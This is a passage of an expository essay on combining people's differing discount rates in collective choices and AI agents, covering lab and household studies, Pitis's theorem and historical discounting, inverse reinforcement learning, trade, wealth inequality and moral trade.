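Jackson and Yariv (2014) also examined how people choose for others with different discount factors. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, they report that three-quarters of their 60 "social planners" were present-biased and only one (fewer than 2%) was time-consistent.

Jackson and Yariv assigned each member of a group a discount factor and worked out what an outcome at each date would be worth to that member in money. The participants never waited for anything, as the 2011 version of the work explains. In one choice, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third received the same amount either way. The planner could give the group 105 units immediately or 160 one period later.

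| Option | Value to the member at 0.2 | Value to the member at 0.9 | Total for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 immediately | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| 160 a period later | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 after one period | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 after two periods | 6 | 130 | 136 |

A planner who wants the largest total takes the 105 when it is immediate, but waits for the 160 when both options are delayed by one period. More than a third of the participants made this pair of choices. Random answers would almost never have produced so much present bias. Over all the choices, a little under a third behaved as if they cared only about the total. The others also tried to limit inequality between members, though most gave this little weight.

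Millner and Heal object that the experiment doesn't test time consistency. Each participant made one-off choices between fixed streams, and nobody asked them to choose again after a period had passed. To find out whether planners keep their plans, researchers would have to let them pick a stream, give the group the first period's outcome, and then let the planners choose again how to continue. The experiment is strong evidence that planners violate stationarity, as they should be expected to do when they take both members into account.

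The objection seems right. A planner who chooses to wait for the 160 when both options are a period away might well stick to that decision a period later because she had promised. But the experiment does show that very few people will make a group follow one member's discount factor, even though that is the only way to be stationary and still respect unanimous preferences.

Denant-Boèmont and colleagues brought 60 participants in Rennes to three sessions, four weeks apart, and had them choose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. People chose alone, for sums of up to €100, and in groups of five, for up to €500. The groups discussed how they meant to vote and then decided by majority. Individuals were impatient and often behaved inconsistently, whereas the groups were patient and highly consistent.

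This is encouraging for a town that would rather let people talk than have an AI add up their discount functions. It is still consistent with the theorem, because the discussion helped members converge, and a group whose members agree no longer has the differences that cause reversals. The choices also spanned only a few weeks, and residents who disagree about the next fifty years for moral reasons may not converge after a conversation.

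### Couples in Spain

Adams and colleagues looked for the same effects in what real households buy. They used a Spanish survey that recorded the spending of 2,083 married couples over four consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. For each couple, they asked whether any stable set of tastes, with one constant discount rate for the household, could explain everything the couple bought, given the prices at the time.

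Only 14% of couples passed. About 15% of randomly generated spending patterns would also have passed, so the assumption that a household has a single rate explained essentially nothing. It did better for the 189 people in the survey who lived alone, which suggests that couples failed partly because their spending combined two people's preferences.

When the researchers then let husband and wife have different discount rates, while keeping each spouse's bargaining power constant over the year, 97.2% of couples passed. This test is easier, but about 59% of random patterns still failed it, so its ease alone doesn't explain the high pass rate. Three-quarters of the couples who passed needed a gap of no more than 0.02 between the spouses' quarterly discount factors, or roughly 8 percentage points a year.

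Adams and colleagues also tested the opposite explanation, in which spouses share a discount rate but renegotiate their bargaining power. When renegotiation was allowed every quarter, 98.4% of couples passed, but so did almost all random patterns. They concluded that different discount rates within couples were the main source of time inconsistency in household spending.

Millner and Heal draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Adams and colleagues, like Jackson and Yariv, count a household as time-consistent only if it is also stationary and time-invariant. The model that fits 97.2% of couples gives each spouse a fixed weight on their total wellbeing since the start of the survey. As with the twins, this is equivalent to weights that drift towards the patient spouse according to the formula. A couple that fits the model sticks to a single plan. On this reading, most of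 the households that Adams and colleagues call time-inconsistent are time-consistent but not time-invariant.

Millner and Heal are right about the definition, but the result only modestly supports their view that people who live together keep account of what each has already had. The survey recorded what couples bought, not what they had planned to buy, so it could not show whether anyone abandoned a plan. A year is also very short. If one spouse has a quarterly factor of 0.99 and the other 0.97, the formula moves the patient spouse's weight from 50% to only 51.5% between the first quarter and the last. Couples may accept a shift that small without noticing it, and we can't tell from their spending whether they would accept 89% after fifty years.

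## Building several people's time preferences into one artificial agent

The weight formula that keeps a group's plans consistent is simple enough for a machine to follow, but it depends on the past, and designers usually give artificial agents their goals in a form that leaves out the past. Pitis proved in 2023 that this form can't combine the goals of people with different discount factors, and proposed a small change that makes combining them possible.

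### Rewards that depend only on the present

In reinforcement learning, the designer describes the agent's world as a set of states and the actions available in each. For the town's reservoir, a state might be the water level and the month, and an action might be releasing a certain amount of water. Each action leads to another state and earns a reward the designer has set. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

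A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. For example, a reward for supplying farms is Markovian if releasing the same amount of water, at the same water level and in the same month, always gives the same reward. If the reward is smaller because the farms had extra water last summer, it is non-Markovian, since the state includes only the water level and the month, not who got water last year.

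Markovian rewards are convenient because an agent with such rewards and a single discount factor doesn't need a memory. Some policy that depends only on the current state will do at least as well as any other.

### An agent that keeps postponing work

Pitis describes an agent that combines two goals, play and work, which could belong to one person or to two people who share the agent. The example has only one state, so every day looks the same, and each day the agent either plays or works. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 for the play goal, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 for the work goal, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent evaluates a plan by adding its value under each goal.

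| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, so the agent plays. The next day it is in the same state, does the same calculation and plays again. It never starts working, so it ends up with the worst plan in the table, worth less than a third of the best one.

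An agent whose policy depends only on the current state cannot carry out the best plan, because to play exactly once it has to remember whether it has already played. With a single state, such an agent has to play every day, work every day, or choose at random with the same odds each day, which gives a total between 1.00 and 3.00.

### Why the discount factors would have to be equal

The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Pitis proves that no method of combining preferences can meet the following conditions together.

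| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rational choice under uncertainty | Each person and the agent rank gambles coherently, so that a gamble's value is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities |
| Dynamic consistency | Each person and the agent are time-consistent |
| Pareto indifference | If everyone finds two plans equally good, so does the agent |
| Unrestricted preferences | The method works for any combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can make a difference |

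The theorem is closely related to Jackson and Yariv's, but it also covers gambles. It uses Pareto indifference, a weaker form of the Pareto principle that doesn't require the agent to favour what everyone favours. Pitis chose this form to allow an agent that counts a sociopath's wishes against a plan. The theorem also covers discount factors that change with the state and action, which Pitis had defended in 2019.

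The proof compares two plans that begin with the same action today and differ only from tomorrow on. Suppose the agent serves Alice and Bob, whose discount factors are γ<sub>A</sub> and γ<sub>B</sub>. Let D<sub>A</sub> be how much better the first plan is than the second for Alice, as she will judge it tomorrow, and let D<sub>B</sub> be the same for Bob. Rational choice and Pareto indifference together imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the agent's value for a plan is a weighted sum of Alice's value and Bob's, with fixed weights w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub>.

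1. The agent can let Alice and Bob each discount their own difference and then add the results. Today's difference between the plans is then w<sub>A</sub>γ<sub>A</sub>D<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>γ<sub>B</sub>D<sub>B</sub>.
2. Dynamic consistency implies that the agent also has a discount factor of its own, γ. So it can add the differences first and then discount the total, which gives γ(w<sub>A</sub>D<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>D<sub>B</sub>).
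3. The two answers must agree for every pair of plans. For a pair that Alice finds equally good, D<sub>A</sub> is zero, and the answers agree only if γ = γ<sub>B</sub>.
4. For a pair that Bob finds equally good, D<sub>B</sub> is zero, and they agree only if γ = γ<sub>A</sub>.

So Alice and Bob must have the same discount factor, which contradicts the assumption that their preferences are unrestricted. In the example of play and work, γ would have to be 0.5 and 0.9 at once.

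Pitis extends the result to systems that choose at random among better and worse options, as language models do when producing text. Engineers often combine goals in such systems by adding their scores, and the same conflict arises if the goals have different discount factors.

### Which assumption to give up

The argument also assumes, without listing it, that the agent's ranking of plans ignores what has already happened. Pitis drops this assumption and keeps the other four. Other work supports this choice for different reasons. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) argues that nobody can judge whether a series of decisions was fair to several people without knowing its history. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) argues that an agent may sometimes be able to satisfy diverse preferences only over a period. It suggests turn-taking and queuing as models, and turn-taking requires the agent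 to know whose turn came last.

A philosopher who thinks that δ should be zero for everyone would give up unrestricted preferences instead. If there is one correct discount factor, the agent can apply it to everyone's interests and the conflict disappears. Pitis leaves this possibility open, but points out that it would replace the preferences people express with idealised ones. Anyone who proposes it has to show that impatient people are mistaken, which requires an argument from outside the mathematics.

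Pareto indifference is hardest to defend when people make different forecasts. Alice and Bob might each find two plans for the reservoir equally good only because she expects a drought and he expects a flood. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason for the agent to treat the plans as equal. Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell noted in 2018 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people disagree about probabilities. Pitis would have the agent use its own probabilities for everybody, which is reasonable if it is better informed.

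Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the theorem's definition of rational choice. They argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected value, and that people may have values they can't measure on a common scale. They also reject the aim of satisfying a group's combined preferences. They would rather each AI system followed standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. The town might agree, for instance, that a reservoir manager should always keep six months' supply. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a rule, but the rule would still trade this year's water against next year's, and patient residents would presumably negotiate for a larger reserve.

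### One remembered number per person

Pitis fixes this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each action, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. Millner and Heal give the same rule for human groups.

In the example, both weights start at 1. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, so the agent plays. The weights then become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. A day of play is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. Play keeps losing value proportionally faster than work, so the agent never plays again and achieves the full 3.20.

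The repair needs very little memory, because the agent stores only one number per person. An agent that stored its whole history would have to distinguish more than a billion possible histories after 30 days, even with only two actions. Once the designer adds the numbers to the description of the state, the rewards are Markovian again and standard training methods work. But if an engineer resets the numbers during a software update, the agent will treat the next day as the first and play again.

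*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar agent that maximises the sum of its users' discounted rewards. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million in the year of construction and then earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

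| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand now | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Expand after one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Expand after two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Expand after three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best compromise is to wait two years before expanding, although neither owner would choose that alone. An agent that redid this calculation every year would always decide to wait two more years, and would never expand. Without a memory, it could do a little better by giving the expansion a one-in-four chance each year, for a total of 13.67. An agent with a memory can carry out the compromise just by counting the years, because the discount factors are constant and it can work out each owner's weight from the time elapsed.

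Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best plan eventually does whatever the most patient person wants, and uses other people's preferences only to break ties. Reaching that point can take a long time if people's discount factors are close. In a problem designed to show this, it takes 762 steps with discount factors of 0.526 and 0.524, and more than 120,000 with 0.50251 and 0.50249.

They also found that simpler agents are harder to design. Finding the best policy that uses no memory is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Finding the best policy that counts steps is fast, provided the discount factors aren't extremely close together, and an ordinary desktop computer handled groups of up to 101 people. This partly answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who list intractability among their objections to maximising combined preferences. However, the method assumes the designer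 already knows everyone's rewards and discount factors.

### Why the first period decides everything

With exact updating, the starting weights and the discount factors determine every later weight, so the agent never consults anyone again. If the preferences of the people it serves later change, it keeps following the ones they had at the start. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship, and Pitis remarks that it is nearly the definition of dynamic consistency.

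Pitis considers two solutions and finds both unsatisfactory. The agent could treat the decision-makers of each period as separate people and give all of them some weight. But if the future has no end, the weights can add up to a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, so the decision-makers in some limited stretch at the beginning still get nearly all the weight. Alternatively, the agent could choose the policy with the best long-run average. In the example, it would then work every day, for a total of 3.00, even though a single day of play at the start would benefit the first decision-maker without making later ones worse off.

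### Historical discounting

The compromise that Pitis proposes is to let the influence of earlier preferences fade. He calls it historical discounting. If y<sub>i</sub> is the weight the agent now gives to person or goal i, the update is

next y<sub>i</sub> = η × y<sub>i</sub> × γ<sub>i</sub>/γ + (1 − η) × w<sub>i</sub>,

where w<sub>i</sub> is the weight that i would get if the agent started today and γ is the agent's overall discount factor. The designer chooses η, a number between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the agent follows the exact repair, and with η = 0 it forgets the past completely. In between, it takes a running average of past and present preferences.

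Pitis tests the rule on a version of the example in which tastes change. Over the first ten days, the wish to play all the time changes to a wish for an occasional day off. A day off earns 0.5 only if the agent has worked the previous nine days, and this new goal has a discount factor of 0.9. The last column of the table shows the value of each result under the first day's preferences.

| η | What the agent does | Value by first-day preferences |
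|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first day's decision-maker gives up only 0.002 out of 3.200, and everyone after the fifty-first day gets the days off that they would never get under exact updating.

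The loss from this concession is so small because the first decision-maker hardly cares about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 51 days has less than 0.5% of the total weight, compared with about 95% for a factor of 0.999. A resident who gives equal weight to people living a century from now could lose a great deal under historical discounting, because her influence would have faded by the years she most wants to protect.

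The rule also gives up strict dynamic consistency. The agent will sometimes abandon a plan because preferences have changed, so someone who accepted less at the start in return for more later may not receive the later benefit. The original problem also returns if η is too low. In the version with fixed tastes, the agent plays forever whenever η is less than two-thirds of γ, which is any η below 0.6 when γ = 0.9.

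### Numbers the designer still has to choose

None of the assumptions determines the agent's overall discount factor, γ. Under exact updating, γ doesn't affect the agent's choices in these examples, because a higher γ lowers all the remembered weights by the same factor. Under historical discounting, it does. If the designer sets γ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the agent escapes endless play once η is above about 0.33 rather than 0.6.

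Pitis mentions several ways to set γ. One is to use the highest individual factor, which is 0.9 in the example. Another is to choose whatever value keeps the weights adding up to 1, so that γ starts at 0.7 and rises towards 0.9. He calls the choice "a normative question", leaves it unanswered, and warns researchers not to accept a solution just because it seems to work. A designer who copies the value from an earlier project is therefore making a judgement about people's interests.

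The starting weights are just as open and often matter more. The assumptions don't even rule out a negative weight. If the starting weight on play is doubled, the repaired agent plays for three days before it begins work, instead of one. Doubling the reward for play has the same effect, so whoever chooses the units for people's rewards also chooses how much influence each person has. Equal weights look fair only if a reward of 1 means the same to everyone, and the theorem gives no way to check that.

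### Inferring discount factors from behaviour

All these methods require each person's discount factor. One way to find it is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two motives for this work: to model how people and animals learn, and to supply a reward function for an artificial agent.

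Researchers often assume the discount factor instead of estimating it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), for example, fixes it at 1 for most of its analysis. A wrong assumption can distort the rest of what a program learns about someone's preferences. Suppose a resident with a factor of 0.5 chooses 100 litres of water this year over 130 next year. A program that assumes she doesn't discount will infer that water will be less useful to her next year, and may plan to give her less of it then.

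Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is Your Discount Factor?* (2024), consider the easier case in which the observer already knows the rewards. Even then, behaviour usually reveals only a range of possible discount factors. In an example with four states and two actions, one policy is best for every discount factor between 0.38 and 0.91. The researchers narrowed the range by changing the environment and watching how the agent adapted. In four simulations with 20 changes each, they estimated a true factor of 0.9 to within about 0.03. But a town can't change its water system 20 times to see how its residents adapt. The simulations also assumed that agents always choose perfectly and never change their discount factor, and that the observer sees what they would do in every state.

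When the observer doesn't know the rewards either, it helps to watch several people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a goal but plan over different periods, such as doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. In one simple test with two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried could explain the behaviour, given a suitable reward function, but about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour.

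In practice, Yao and colleagues' algorithms recovered the order of the experts' discount factors but not always the exact values. From the order alone, an agent would know who is more patient, but not how fast to shift the weights. The method also assumes that everyone has the same goal. If one resident wants irrigation and another wants fishing, a difference in goals can look like a difference in patience. Yao and colleagues leave that case to future work.

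Present bias makes the problem worse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising −16 and the benefit afterwards 30. She discounts hyperbolically, giving an outcome t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

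Her choice depends on how she handles this conflict. If she is resolute, she joins and exercises. If she is naive about her future choices, she joins and then goes home. If she foresees that she would go home, she never joins. An observer who sees her stay at home could wrongly conclude that she doesn't value exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that more observation can't fully solve this. In almost any environment, and for almost any constant discount factor, some other set of rewards would lead a person to behave in exactly the same way but make a different plan best for someone who discounts at that constant factor. This holds even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts. If the town wants its AI to plan consistently for residents who have trouble keeping to their own plans, it will have to ask them what they want as well as watch them.

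## Letting people keep their own rates through separate shares, trade and local choice

An AI doesn't need a common discount rate for things it can divide. It can give each person a share, let them use it at their own pace and leave the shares alone afterwards, as with the twins' inheritance. It also doesn't need to estimate anyone's discount factor, because each person decides when to spend.

Even the town's reservoir, which has only one water level, can be partly divided by giving each household its own water account. Suppose the AI credits each account with an equal share of each month's inflow, which the household can use or store. Impatient households might empty their accounts by August, while patient ones might carry water into the next year. The water level would then depend on how much households chose to store, so the AI would not have to set a target. The town would still need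 rules about evaporation and whose water is lost when the reservoir overflows. Accounts also wouldn't settle disputes about the level itself, which affects fishing and flood risk.

### A trade between two people

Suppose two people each have a right to 50 units of some good this year and 50 next year, and nobody can store it. One has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Both have logarithmic utility, so a given percentage rise in consumption always does them the same amount of good (η = 1 in the Ramsey rule). With separate shares alone, each would consume 50 units a year, but both can do better by trading because their discount factors differ.

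The impatient person would give up as many as 2 units next year to get one more unit this year, while the patient person would give up a unit this year for at least about 1.11 units next year. Both gain from trading at any price between those figures. The market price is the one at which the impatient person wants to buy as many of this year's units as the patient person wants to sell.

1. Let q be the price of one unit next year, measured in units this year. Each person's rights are worth W = 50 + 50q.
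2. A person with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of β consumes W/(1 + β) this year and spends the rest of W on next year.
3. Together they must consume the 100 units available this year, so W/1.5 + W/1.9 = 100, which gives W = 83.8 and q = 0.676.

One unit this year therefore costs 1.48 units next year. The impatient person gets 5.9 extra units now and gives back 8.7 later.

| | This year | Next year |
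|---|---|---|
| Impatient person (0.5) | 55.9 | 41.3 |
| Patient person (0.9) | 44.1 | 58.7 |

Both are better off by their own standards. An AI that applied a compromise factor of 0.7 to both would find no benefit in the trade and would leave them at 50 and 50.

The gain is small, however. Each person values the trade about as much as 1% more consumption in both years, even though their discount factors are very far apart. For factors of 0.85 and 0.95, the gain is about 0.04%. Trade matters more over long periods because differences in patience compound.

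### How an AI could arrange exchanges

An AI could ask each person how much they would trade at several exchange rates between units now and units next year, adjust the rate until the offers match, and ask everyone to confirm. It could also hold next year's units in an account, so that the impatient person can't take the extra units now and refuse to hand over the later ones.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of this idea. Every user starts with the same amount of a virtual currency, and their AI assistants use it to bid for shared resources. The proposal builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test of fairness, under which nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. The trade above passes this test because both people's rights are worth 83.8 at the market price, so each could have afforded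 what the other chose.

Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair result, since a more capable assistant may bid more cleverly. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that people who don't have an assistant, or don't want one in the market, would need to be represented in some other way.

An assistant that knew the discount factor of the other assistant's client could push the terms of the trade close to that client's limit. In the example, the impatient person would give up to 10.0 units next year for the 5.9 units now, and the patient person would accept as little as 7.5.

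*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how knowing the other side's values affects trade by having pairs of AI agents trade two kinds of goods. When each agent knew only which good the other side valued more, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the possible combined gains. When the agents knew each other's exact values, it achieved 91%. In markets where one side had more scope to exploit the other, exact information raised that side's gains by 11 percentage points and cut the other's by 22.5. Some models did better with exact information, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which rose from 72% to 86%.

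Results were close to the best possible when a mediator had the exact values and aimed for the largest total gain that both agents would accept. The town therefore has some reason to share residents' exact discount factors with a neutral mediator but not with other residents' assistants.

Erdogan and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment from December 2025 in which about seventy people had Claude agents bargain for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. The participants swapped the goods soon afterwards, but a trade that takes twenty years to complete would depend much more on enforcement.

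### Patient people end up with most of the wealth

Suppose two people with logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 are each entitled to half of a fixed yearly supply forever, and can sell their share of any future year's supply. The market then gives the following result.

| Year | Impatient person's share | Patient person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 17% |
| 25 | 64% | 36% |
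| 50 | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 7% | 93% |

The impatient person gets far more than half for decades but eventually has almost nothing. A shared reservoir with drifting weights would not give her that early compensation.

Frank Ramsey predicted this at the end of his 1928 paper, writing that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the prediction for an economy in which nobody can borrow. Such an economy has only one steady state, where wealth no longer changes hands. In that state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

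This happens because the return on capital settles at the most patient household's discount rate. If that rate is 1%, saving earns too little to make someone with a rate of 5% wait, so she spends whatever capital she has.

Mitra and Sorger explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013) that Becker did not prove an economy would ever reach this state. In models where time moves in separate steps, ownership can keep shifting, and wealth can even follow chaotic paths. Mitra and Sorger proved that if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's model, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

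The ban on borrowing protects impatient people in these models. Mitra and Sorger cite a 1982 proof by Truman Bewley that without such a ban, everyone except the most patient eventually consumes nothing. In effect, the others have already sold their future wages. An AI that let people sell their rights to water decades in advance could have the same effect. The town could prevent this by making part of each right unsellable. If nobody could sell more than half of their right to any year's water, the impatient person's share in the table would never fall below 25%. But this rule would also block some trades that both people want.

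Real economies are far from Becker's steady state. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) measured the patience of about 3,600 middle-aged Danes with choices about real money and linked the results to official wealth records. On average, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth for their age than the least patient third. Patience predicted a person's rank about as well as education did, but only half as well as parents' wealth.

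About three-quarters of the link between patience and wealth remained after the researchers controlled for income, education, parents' wealth and other factors. The attitudes people reported at 18 to 21 also predicted their wealth about thirty years later, which makes it less likely that wealth simply made them patient. The process Ramsey described therefore seems to be real, but it is fairly weak in Denmark.

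One reason may be that real populations change. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) modelled an economy where newcomers keep arriving with no wealth, and found that less patient people can then own some of the capital in the long run. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from Becker's outcome to this one.

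### Whether this is fair

An impatient person who ends up poor at least had more to spend earlier. *Time-consistent fair social choice* (Miyagishima, 2023) gives the example of Al, who was born rich and wasted his money, and Bill, who was born poor and saved. Al is now poorer than Bill. Taking from Bill to help Al seems unfair to Bill, but leaving Al in poverty seems harsh.

Miyagishima proved that a society can't completely forgive past spending if it also wants to keep its plans and respect unanimous preferences. By complete forgiveness he means that a transfer from someone better off to someone who has nothing, and will continue to have nothing, is always an improvement, whatever happened before. The conflict arises even if everyone is equally patient. In this example based on his proof, both men have a discount factor of 0.5 and value each unit of consumption equally.

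| Plan | Bill's consumption | Al's consumption | Value to Bill | Value to Al |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, then 10 every year | 20, then 0 every year | 10 | 20 |
| B | 0, then 8 every year | 20, then 2 every year | 8 | 22 |
| C | 8, then 2 every year | 8, then 12 every year | 10 | 20 |
| D | 8, then 0 every year | 8, then 14 every year | 8 | 22 |

1. After the first year, forgiveness favours B over A, because Al has nothing under A.
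2. A society that keeps its plans must therefore favour B over A from the start.
3. Both men find A and C equally good, and also B and D. So the society must favour D over C.
4. But Bill has nothing after the first year under D, so forgiveness favours C over D, which is a contradiction.

Miyagishima would instead give priority to whoever is worst off over their whole life since the starting date, which would be Bill even when Al has nothing.

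I think a guaranteed minimum is a better answer, as long as the town announces it at the start. Bill would then know what he might have to contribute, so helping Al would not break a promise to him. The minimum would reward overspending a little, but a town that won't let Al starve has to accept some of that. The case for holding Al responsible is also weaker if he spent early because of hardship, or if Bill's wealth came partly from his parents.

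### People who can't trade and things that can't be divided

A market between living people also leaves out everyone not yet born. A resident of 2100 can't offer anyone today a share of her income in return for leaving the aquifer clean. If the AI divided the town's whole fund between current residents, trade would help them arrange their own spending but would not ensure that anything was left for her. The town could put a share in trust for later residents, but somebody alive today would have to decide its size.

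Other things are hard to divide because everyone gets the same outcome. Neighbours share one climate, and a country has one public debt, although a patient citizen can partly offset that debt by saving enough to pay her own future share. Irreversible choices are particularly hard on patient people. If half the residents want to drain a wetland and half want to keep it, dividing it between them works only if half a wetland can survive.

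Local choice can help. Two districts with separate reservoirs could keep different amounts of water in reserve, and residents could move to the district that suits them. But moving is expensive, and children don't choose where they grow up. A district that lets its dam decay may flood the towns downstream, so local choice works best for decisions whose effects stay local.

When a decision has to be the same for everyone, people who disagree can use side payments to compensate each other. In the original reservoir example, where a litre does 10% more good next summer, the patient resident values storing a litre at 0.045 litres more than releasing it, while the impatient resident values storing it at 0.065 litres less. If the town stores the water by default, the impatient resident could pay the patient one the equivalent of 0.055 litres to agree to its release, and both would gain.

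If the water would do 15% more good next summer, he would gain about 0.09 litres from storing it and she would lose only about 0.02, so it would make sense for him to pay her to store it. Who pays therefore depends on the forecast and the default, and side payments favour people who can afford them.

### Patient and impatient donors

People also influence shared goods by paying for them. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies donors who support the same good but differ in patience. Economists usually assume such donors share a discount rate, and he shows that dropping this assumption substantially changes their predicted behaviour. In the simplest cases, patient donors give nothing at first and impatient donors give nothing later.

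In a small example, two groups want to fund a library for three years. The impatient group has £70,000 and a yearly discount factor of 0.5, while the patient group has £30,000 and a factor of 0.9. The money earns no interest, and both groups have logarithmic utility from the library's total spending each year, whoever pays for it. The table gives each year's total in thousands of pounds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
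|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient group's ideal | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| Patient group's ideal | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| Both commit at the same time | 51 | 26 | 23 |
| Impatient group commits first | 57 | 23 | 20 |
| Each must spend at least a third of its money by the end of year 1 and two-thirds by the end of year 2 | 57 | 29 | 14 |

If the groups commit at the same time, the impatient group pays for all of year 1 and most of year 2, and the patient group pays for the rest of year 2 and all of year 3. If the impatient group commits first, it can spend more in year 1, because it knows the patient group will not leave the library without money later. Trammell calls this a "first-mover advantage" and finds that less patient donors also have it beyond this example.

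The last row of the table shows a possible effect of laws that make charitable funds pay out a minimum every year. In the example, the rule makes the patient group spend £10,000 a year. The impatient group then saves some of its own money for later, until the two groups' total spending exactly matches the impatient group's ideal, so the patient group loses all its influence over when the money is spent.

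Waiting can be especially valuable for a small patient donor. In Trammell's model, the benefit of following the donor's own low discount rate rather than a higher one typically grows without limit as the donor's share of the money shrinks, because if others spend nearly all their money early, the donor has little competition to fund the later years. This assumes that the donor's fund survives and that its managers keep to its purpose, which gets less certain with every decade.

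### Trading on moral differences

Living people who care about those who can't trade can partly make up for their absence by trading on their behalf. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. He agrees to become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the world is better for it.

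The same kind of trade can work between people who disagree about the future. Suppose a landowner can make £30 by pumping from an old well, which will do £200 of damage to other people in a hundred years. She discounts their losses at 5% a year, so the damage counts for about £1.50 in her decision. Her neighbour discounts at 1%, so to him it counts for £74. If he pays her £50 to leave the well alone, each of them gains by their own discount rate. People alive in a hundred years benefit too, but their protection depends on how many people like the neighbour there are and how much money those people have.

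People spending money to defeat each other can also trade. Ord imagines two colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign, but then agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Residents paying for rival campaigns about the reservoir could likewise agree to give the money to the hospital.

Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. The neighbour has to know that the landowner isn't pumping at night, which he could check with a meter. He also has to know that she would have pumped if he hadn't paid her, which no meter can measure and which gets harder to judge over longer periods. Some people might even threaten to pump in the hope of being paid not to. An AI could match people with suitable partners and hold payments until they keep their promises, but it would have the same difficulty working out what they would have done without payment.

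### An assistant that follows one person's rate

If each person has their own AI assistant, it could apply that person's discount rate to decisions about their savings, work and health. When a user has thought about her priorities and consistently prefers to spend early, following her wishes respects her right to run her own life. Present bias makes this harder, because what she wants in advance may differ from what she wants when the moment comes.

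Suppose a user can get £200 of her wages three days early for a £5 fee, which is equivalent to about 300% interest a year. If she says a week ahead that she wants the money early, and says the same on the day, her preference is at least stable, though the assistant should check whether she is short of cash. If she says every month that she won't do it again and then does, the assistant has to choose which of her wishes to follow.

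Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than simply match a person's preferences, because preferences change and conflict between contexts. A good human assistant would probably mention the pattern and offer to help, for example by waiting a day before requesting an advance unless the user says it is urgent. The user should be free to refuse. Her earlier plan isn't automatically wiser than her choice on the day, since some people make plans that are much too strict.

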